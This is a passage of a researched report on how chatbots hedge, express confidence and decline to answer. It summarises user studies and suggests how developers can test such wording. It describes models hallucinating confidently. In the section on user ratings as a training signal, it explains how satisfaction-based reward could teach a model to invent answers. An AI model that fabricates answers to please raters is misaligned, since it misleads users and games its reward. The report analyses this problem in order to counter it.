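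Trust fell by 0.57 points on average after a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Confident answers earned more trust at first, which may explain part of the difference. But the pattern also fits research on human speakers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while speakers who hedged keep more of people's trust.

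Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but participants in the experiment initially trusted percentages least. The experiment can't show whether that lower trust was useful, because participants rated a screenshot and didn't decide whether to act on the answer.

### Marking, removing or blurring the doubtful part

A long answer may contain both solid and doubtful claims. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared ways of handling the doubtful ones with 148 IBM employees. Each employee read four short biographies by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average, and judged whether one statement about the person in each was correct. They had a link to Wikipedia.

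One example sentence is "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950". If the move is doubtful, the product can highlight either the doubtful part or the reliable part. It can also cut the doubtful part ("He studied architecture [..]") or make it less specific ("before moving to another country in the 1950s").

| Version | Trust beliefs (1–5) | Correct judgments | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|
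| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing or blurring the doubtful parts clearly led to better judgments than highlighting them. It also led to higher trust beliefs than all three versions that left those parts in. Trust and good decisions rose together here because the text contained fewer errors. The highlighted version did worst, but the difference between it and the unchanged text could be due to chance.

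These results are a best case for hiding doubtful content, because people had already checked every fact by hand and the researchers corrected the vague sentences themselves. An automatic detector would miss some errors and remove some true facts, and the remaining text would look just as clean. Users also can't check claims that are hidden from them. If someone asks which city the architect moved to, "another country" doesn't answer the question, and the model should say it isn't sure of the city.

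Highlighting uncertainty can also backfire. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for individual words made people agree with the AI more without helping them find errors. Showing uncertainty for the relations between things made them click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

### Conversational delivery

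An assistant's tone can raise users' trust even when the content is wrong. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

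The researchers also tested ways of prompting people to check answers. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer, which nearly half did when given the choice. Those people may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the button probably didn't cause the whole drop.

Kim and colleagues found no sign that first-person doubt makes a chatbot sound more human. Human-likeness ratings were 3.00 for answers with first-person hedges and 3.07 for unhedged answers. A product can therefore use "I'm not sure" without adopting a chatty style.

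Outside experiments, most users carry on without questioning the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify what users wrote after receiving an answer in 489,283 real exchanges. When the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, the user asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Both reactions were more common when the answer expressed uncertainty, and the link was slightly stronger for asking than for disputing. This is a correlation, and users may also have checked elsewhere without telling the chatbot. The answers often gave them little to check. Although 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, only 1.33% contained a web address in the saved record.

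### When "probably" means different things

A hedge can also fail because the user takes it to express a different probability than the model's. Ulmer and colleagues review research in which people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also took "possible" to mean a higher chance when the stakes were higher, as with deafness compared with insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. For "likely", *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites one study in which the average reading was 72% and another in which the middle half of readings ran from 55% to 85%.

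Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All four figures are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "pretty" and "fairly" may therefore be only four responses, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be chance.

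Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity, but a figure such as 65% can make the model seem more precise than it is, and some users find percentages hard to interpret.

Models also use phrases of doubt unreliably. Even an unusual use of "perhaps" could be useful if a model always used it for the same level of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They measured how consistent a model's repeated answers were when it used each phrase, and took this as a measure of its internal confidence. They then checked whether the phrase went with the same confidence on other questions.

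For GPT-5, the confidence linked to a phrase was off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from a different set. Much of the consistency in how phrases ranked across sets came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. On a scale where 1 means phrases rank the same on every set, Qwen3 32B scored 0.88, but only 0.27 without the unhedged sentences. A user can therefore learn something from whether this model hedges, but little from whether it writes "probably" or "perhaps".

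Telling a model to hedge when it is unsure brings how confident it sounds somewhat closer to how often it is right. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had people rate how confident thousands of phrases sounded, then used the ratings to score models' answers. On SimpleQA, the instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's average gap between the two from 48 to 34 percentage points. That gap is still far too large for users to rely on how confident an answer sounds.

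### Choosing the words

Developers should therefore base hedges on a confidence figure they have checked against real answers, rather than let the model choose the wording by default. Two or three levels are enough, since neither models nor readers can reliably distinguish a dozen degrees of confidence. A product might state an answer plainly when the figure is high, open with "I'm not sure, but I think" when it is lower, and give no answer when it falls below a set threshold. Phrases such as "I am certain" should be very rare, because readers hardly ever question an answer that contains them.

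A chatbot's hedge should be in the first person and attached to the doubtful claim. If a user asks about a local museum and only the opening year is in doubt, a poor answer would be "The museum is in the old customs house and may have opened around 1962, although information can vary and AI can make mistakes." The user can't tell whether the year, the building or both are uncertain, and the disclaimer at the end would fit any answer.

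A better answer would be: "The museum is in the old customs house. I'm not sure when it opened, but I think it was 1962. The museum's website should have the date." Here the model gives the location without hedging, and the user knows what to check and where. If the year isn't important to the user, the model could leave it out, or write "in the 1960s" if it is confident of the decade. It shouldn't add a long explanation of why 1962 is plausible, because that could make the user more confident without making the date more likely to be right.

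A product that shows a percentage should explain it in a sentence, such as "About 70 out of 100 answers with this rating are correct." The developer must have test results that support the figure. None of these studies tested that exact sentence, but it rules out the interpretation that the chatbot has already verified the answer.

The wording still needs to be tested with the product's own users, since most of these experiments used American participants, single sessions and made-up tasks. The developer can show two groups a mix of right and wrong answers, with hedges for only one group, and let people check the answers as they normally would. It should then count how many right answers each group accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects. The developer should keep the hedges if they lead people to accept fewer wrong answers while still accepting nearly all the right ones, even if satisfaction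 scores fall.

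## How users judge a model that declines

Users can act on a hedged answer, but when a model declines, they have no answer to accept or reject. They may still draw conclusions about the model and its other answers.

In August 2025, a viral post on X showed ChatGPT replying "I don't know – and I can't reliably find out." TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don't know'* welcomed the reply and suggested people might trust a chatbot's answers more if it admits when it has none. The article also acknowledged that "I don't know" may look like a fault to users who don't realize the alternative is a hallucination.

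### The selective adviser

Suppose two advisers each know the answers to seven out of ten questions. One answers all ten and gets seven right (70%). The other says "I don't know" to two of the three she would have got wrong, so seven of her eight answers are right (88%). Anyone who knows she does this should trust her answers more than the first adviser's.

Declining to answer builds trust only if users take it as a sign of high standards. They could just as easily conclude that the model doesn't know much. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users may see a model as cautious if it declines occasionally, but as incompetent if it declines often.

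Research on human advisers gives the idea some support. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, in which people did not necessarily react badly to advisers who expressed uncertainty. They also cite a 2025 study by Mauricio Palmeira and Timothy Heath, in which advisers sometimes seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions. But other studies they cite found that people often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Expressing uncertainty also differs from declining, because an uncertain adviser still makes a prediction.

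### An experiment with 599 people

In February 2026, Nahar and colleagues tested the idea on 599 people in the United States. Each participant saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with one reply to each, in what looked like a live chat. The researchers had prepared the replies with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some were correct. Others were hallucinations, which the models produced by changing important details of a correct answer, such as the claim that American lawyers may exaggerate details if it helps their client. The rest were slight variations on "I'm unable to answer that question".

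The model declined no questions in one group, two questions in two groups, and four in the other two. In one group of each pair, it also gave a reason for declining, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the actual answers were correct and half were hallucinations, and participants didn't learn which were which.

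They rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. The last column is the average rating over all 18 replies and can be calculated from the other three columns.

| Group | Correct answers | Hallucinations | Declined | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None declined | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two declined, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two declined, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
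| Four declined, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four declined, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

All the groups liked correct answers best and hallucinations second, and the four groups that saw the model decline questions liked that least. Participants rated hallucinations about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy and correct answers about 3.9, so they had some sense that the hallucinations were worse. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value getting a definite answer, apart from whether they think it is accurate. That is probably part of the explanation, but 3.1 is a high rating for answers that were all false, so many participants must also have failed to recognize that they were false.

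Giving a reason raised participants' satisfaction with declining from 1.23 to 1.91 when the model declined twice. When it declined four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Participants in that group saw each of the two reasons twice, so the reasons may have started to sound like stock excuses. Even the highest score for declining was more than a point below the score for a hallucination.

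Participants' ratings did not show the hoped-for gain in credibility when the model sometimes declined to answer. They rated its correct answers 3.98 for accuracy when it never declined and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it sometimes did, differences that could be due to chance. They also didn't think the model was more confident in the answers it gave when it sometimes declined. Frequent declining did not detectably harm the credibility of the other answers either.

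At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether it was competent and trustworthy and whether they intended to use it again. The model that never declined scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). A large penalty for declining is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a small one is possible. Declining four questions without giving a reason lowered average satisfaction by almost half a point but had no clear effect on the overall rating. A company that looks only at ratings of single replies could easily overestimate how much declining harms its product.

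People also seem to approve of declining in principle. They gave an average of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that it is more ethical for AI systems to refuse than to risk giving false information, and 3.7 to a statement about feeling reassured when AI admits its limits. (The appendix marks both statements as reverse-coded, so this assumes that the published averages are from before the reversal.)

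### People who want a definite answer

Users differed in a way that the average overall rating does not show. Before the experiment, participants answered six questions about their need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. One item was "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

Participants with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above the mean) rated the model that never declined 0.41 points higher than the models that did. Those with a low need rated it 0.24 points lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants with a high need objected to the declining systems as a whole, though they were no more dissatisfied than others with individual declined questions.

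People with a high need for closure were also worse at recognizing hallucinations. Their accuracy ratings for correct and false answers differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. The users who most prefer a model that always answers are therefore somewhat easier to mislead. Nahar and colleagues advise developers not to lower the answer threshold to please these users, and suggest more detailed explanations or clearer next steps instead.

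### Why this was a hard test for declining

Half of the answers the declining models gave in this experiment were false, the same share as for the model that never declined, so participants were right not to trust those answers more. The experiment shows that saying "I'm unable to answer" doesn't by itself make a model's other answers more credible. It can't show whether users would notice if a model's answers were more reliable because it declined the questions it would get wrong.

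The questions also made declining look bad. They came from TruthfulQA, a set of general questions, and the researchers skipped obscure topics. People can reasonably expect a chatbot to know whether lawyers may lie for their clients, so a model that declines to answer seems too cautious. The same reply might seem sensible if the question were about a stranger's birthday.

The scripted replies were also poorly worded. Even those that gave a reason were hardly better than the bare "I can't answer that" that OpenAI counts as a violation. None gave a partial answer or suggested where to look. Nahar and colleagues didn't test anything like the reply about the missing March report in the sales example, which does both.

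Finally, the participants hadn't chosen the questions, didn't need the answers and lost nothing by believing a false one. They also rated how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", which almost guarantees a low score when the model doesn't give one.

### When errors have consequences

An earlier experiment, *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), measured both how people used a system's suggestions and how they rated the system. In it, 108 people decided whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from a simulated program. Ten of the 30 phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". For these, the program gave one group correct suggestions, another group wrong ones and the third group none.

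People labeled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly with correct suggestions, 69% with no suggestion and 42% with wrong ones. But they trusted the program about equally, rating its trustworthiness 5.78 out of 7 when it was right, 5.72 when it made no suggestion and 5.88 when it was wrong. A trust survey would not have shown which program was misleading its users. Of the people given wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions hadn't influenced them.

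These figures also suggest that declining is worthwhile when a program's suggestions on such phrases are right less than about 79% of the time, because people would label more phrases correctly without them. This rough estimate assumes that right and wrong suggestions have the same effects when people see a mixture of both.

Those participants never learned which suggestions were wrong, but users of real products sometimes do. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, an AI answer and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. In ordinary rounds, the simulated AI was right 70%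 of the time and was usually more confident when it was right.

One group had ten ordinary rounds, then five in which the AI was confident and wrong, then 45 more ordinary ones. After the errors, they bet about 5 cents per round, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only ordinary rounds. They were also worse at judging whether the AI's answers were right (78% correct, compared with 89%).

Trust recovered slowly. In a second experiment, people who had seen five confident errors still bet only 5.3 cents in the last 20 rounds, compared with 6.8 cents for those who had seen none. By then they could judge the answers almost as well as the others, so their caution was costing them money. A single confident error had no clear effect.

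Another group saw the AI state low confidence in five correct answers. Their bets fell much less than those of the group that saw confident errors, but they later earned only 4.2 cents per round. That was close to the other group's 4.0 cents and well below the 5.2 cents earned by users who saw neither problem. A model that constantly states low confidence in correct answers can therefore harm users even if they forgive it.

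The results of this game show a harm of hallucinations that Nahar and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure. A false answer can get a decent rating when the user reads it and still reduce trust in dozens of later answers once the user finds out it was false. Whether the user finds out depends on the subject. Someone who goes to a restaurant at an invented opening time will discover the error that evening, but an invented date for a medieval battle may never be discovered. Declining has the best chance of earning trust where users regularly find out what was true, though the results don't show that it builds trust, because the AI in this game never declined.

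### Asking the user instead

If the user knows the missing information, the model can ask for it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect what people do with the answer. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half got a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then got a recommendation that followed those preferences.

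Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They accepted more of both the good and the faulty recommendations, so they were no better at telling them apart. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because those recommendations fitted their preferences better. But they accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it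 was elsewhere. They may have assumed that the assistant had already taken care of whatever it asked about.

Asking the user for missing information is still right in many cases, but the developer should then have the software check the final answer against every requirement the user stated. The answer could also list those requirements so the user can check them quickly.

### Would users leave?

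Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in 2025 that users would leave a chatbot that often declines to answer. If he is right, a company that trains its model to admit ignorance could lose customers to a rival whose model makes things up. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Scaled Cognition, describes a similar pressure in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. He points out that developers optimize for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth.

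The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that ChatGPT would be far more valuable if users could count on it to either tell the truth or admit that it doesn't know.

Some evidence seems to favor Xing, but it concerns refusals to help rather than admissions that the model lacks data. On Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites Stefan Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a reply's win rate from 36% to 8%. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial help.

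The 8% is a poor estimate of how often "I don't know" would win a vote, because these users met a model that refused to help, not one that lacked the data. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) also classifies the two kinds of refusal separately. A user refused on ethical grounds may feel judged, or may know that another chatbot would comply, but neither reaction makes much sense when the model declines because it doesn't have, say, the March sales report.

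Kireyev also measured whether people kept chatting after a refusal. Chatbots' wording is partly random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply with a nearly identical one another time. Comparing what users do next in each case gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. In 7 of 13 samples of real conversations, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. The data cover only risky requests to older models, and users who leave one conversation may still return to the product.

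A company could use the same method to test Xing's prediction. It would search its records for nearly identical questions that its model sometimes answered and sometimes declined for lack of data, then compare how many users came back the following week after each response. Counting only further messages could mislead, because people also write again when they are stuck. In one of Kireyev's samples, refusals seemed to increase the number of users who continued, which he attributes to persistent users retrying their requests.

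In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants' overall rating of the model, which included their intention to use it again, didn't clearly fall even when it declined 22% of questions. This is only modest reassurance that users would keep using such a model, because the participants were in a paid session of about 17 minutes and had no rival chatbot to switch to.

A chatbot with search and access to the right files should have to decline less often. A hospital or law firm that would have to pay for a wrong answer has good reason to prefer a model that declines.

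Xing's objection is strongest for a general chatbot whose users rarely notice its errors. But none of these studies measured whether people leave a chatbot because it says it lacks the data to answer, so his prediction remains untested.

### User ratings as a training signal

Developers can use people's ratings of replies as the reward in reinforcement learning, and Nahar and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to guess. They imagine a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and gets two replies. One is the false answer "State College", and the other is that the model isn't confident enough to answer. The user may prefer the first because it is concrete, even if they suspect it is wrong.

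Their satisfaction ratings show how strong this incentive could be. Take the group that was kindest to declining, where the averages were 3.77 for a correct answer, 2.99 for a hallucination and 1.91 for declining with a reason. Rescale these so that declining earns 0 and a correct answer earns 1:

reward for a hallucination = (2.99 − 1.91)/(3.77 − 1.91) ≈ 0.58

The error penalty is therefore −0.58, so a wrong answer earns a bonus more than half as large as the one for a correct answer. With these ratings as the reward, a model does better by guessing than by declining, even when it is certain to be wrong.

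The same thing happens in GRPO, which compares several replies to one question. In the example with one correct reply, four wrong ones and three that decline, the satisfaction ratings average 2.68. The wrong replies score above that average and the ones that decline score below it, so training makes the model more likely to give wrong answers and less likely to decline. Unlike training on a reward of 1 or 0, training on the ratings pushes the model to make something up even when none of the eight replies is correct.

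This is a calculation from survey averages, and Nahar and colleagues didn't train a model. Companies can also give their raters time to check facts and tell them to mark down invented answers. Preference training mostly made the Tülu 3 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested better at declining, so human preferences don't have to make models worse at it. The danger is greatest when the reward comes from ordinary users who react to a reply without checking it.

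A developer could try to correct the ratings by deducting points for errors. An answer threshold of 75% would require deducting about 6.7 points from every wrong answer, more than the whole five-point scale. The developer would also need a grader that can recognize wrong answers. With such a grader, it is simpler to reward correctness and use satisfaction only to choose between equally correct replies, such as two ways of declining. The increase from 1.23 to 1.91 shows that the wording of such replies can make a real difference to satisfaction.

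### Running a user test

A company can find out how its own users respond by testing three versions of its product on the same questions:

1. The model answers everything.
2. The model declines when its confidence is below the threshold, and it gives a reason and a next step.
3. The model declines just as often, with the same wording, but on questions picked at random.

Comparing the second and third versions shows whether users notice that the second declines selectively. If they trust the second version's answers more, they have noticed that those answers are more reliable. If they trust both equally, any extra trust compared with the first version comes only from the act of declining.

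The questions should be ones that real users have asked and that the developer can answer correctly. Each participant uses one version. After each reply, they decide whether to act on it, check it elsewhere or go without an answer, and only then rate their satisfaction. Small payments can give these decisions consequences if participants who act on a wrong answer lose an amount that matches the product's error penalty. Dhuliawala and colleagues' bets are a good alternative because they also show how strongly people rely on an answer.

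Participants should learn the outcomes only in the second half of the session. This lets researchers see how participants react before they can tell which answers are wrong and how their trust changes once they can.

| What to measure | How | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A rating of each reply | To choose between wordings |
| Perceived trustworthiness | A rating of the whole system, before and after participants learn the outcomes | To see whether trust follows the system's real accuracy |
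| Appropriate reliance | The share of right answers that people act on and of wrong answers that they don't | To decide whether the model should decline |

A made-up example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right. A selective version declines 25 questions, including 20 it would have got wrong, so it gives 65 right answers and 10 wrong ones. With both versions, users act on 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

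Users act on 63 right answers and 21 wrong ones with the first version, and on 58.5 right answers and 7 wrong ones with the selective version. The selective version is better if the error penalty is above about 0.3, even if users never find the missing answers elsewhere. But if users rate replies as Nahar and colleagues' participants did, average satisfaction would be about 3.5 for the first version and 3.1 for the selective one. A company that chose by satisfaction would therefore pick the first version, even though its users would act on three times as many wrong answers.

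The test needs enough participants, since Zheng and colleagues had 90 per group, each judging two faulty recommendations, and could only just detect a difference of 13 percentage points. The company should also include the questions about need for closure and analyze high and low scorers separately, because their reactions can cancel out in the average.

The company should also record what people do after the model declines. If they find the right answer by following the model's suggested next step, they have lost only some time. If they give up or guess, the company should improve that next step before it considers lowering the threshold for answering.
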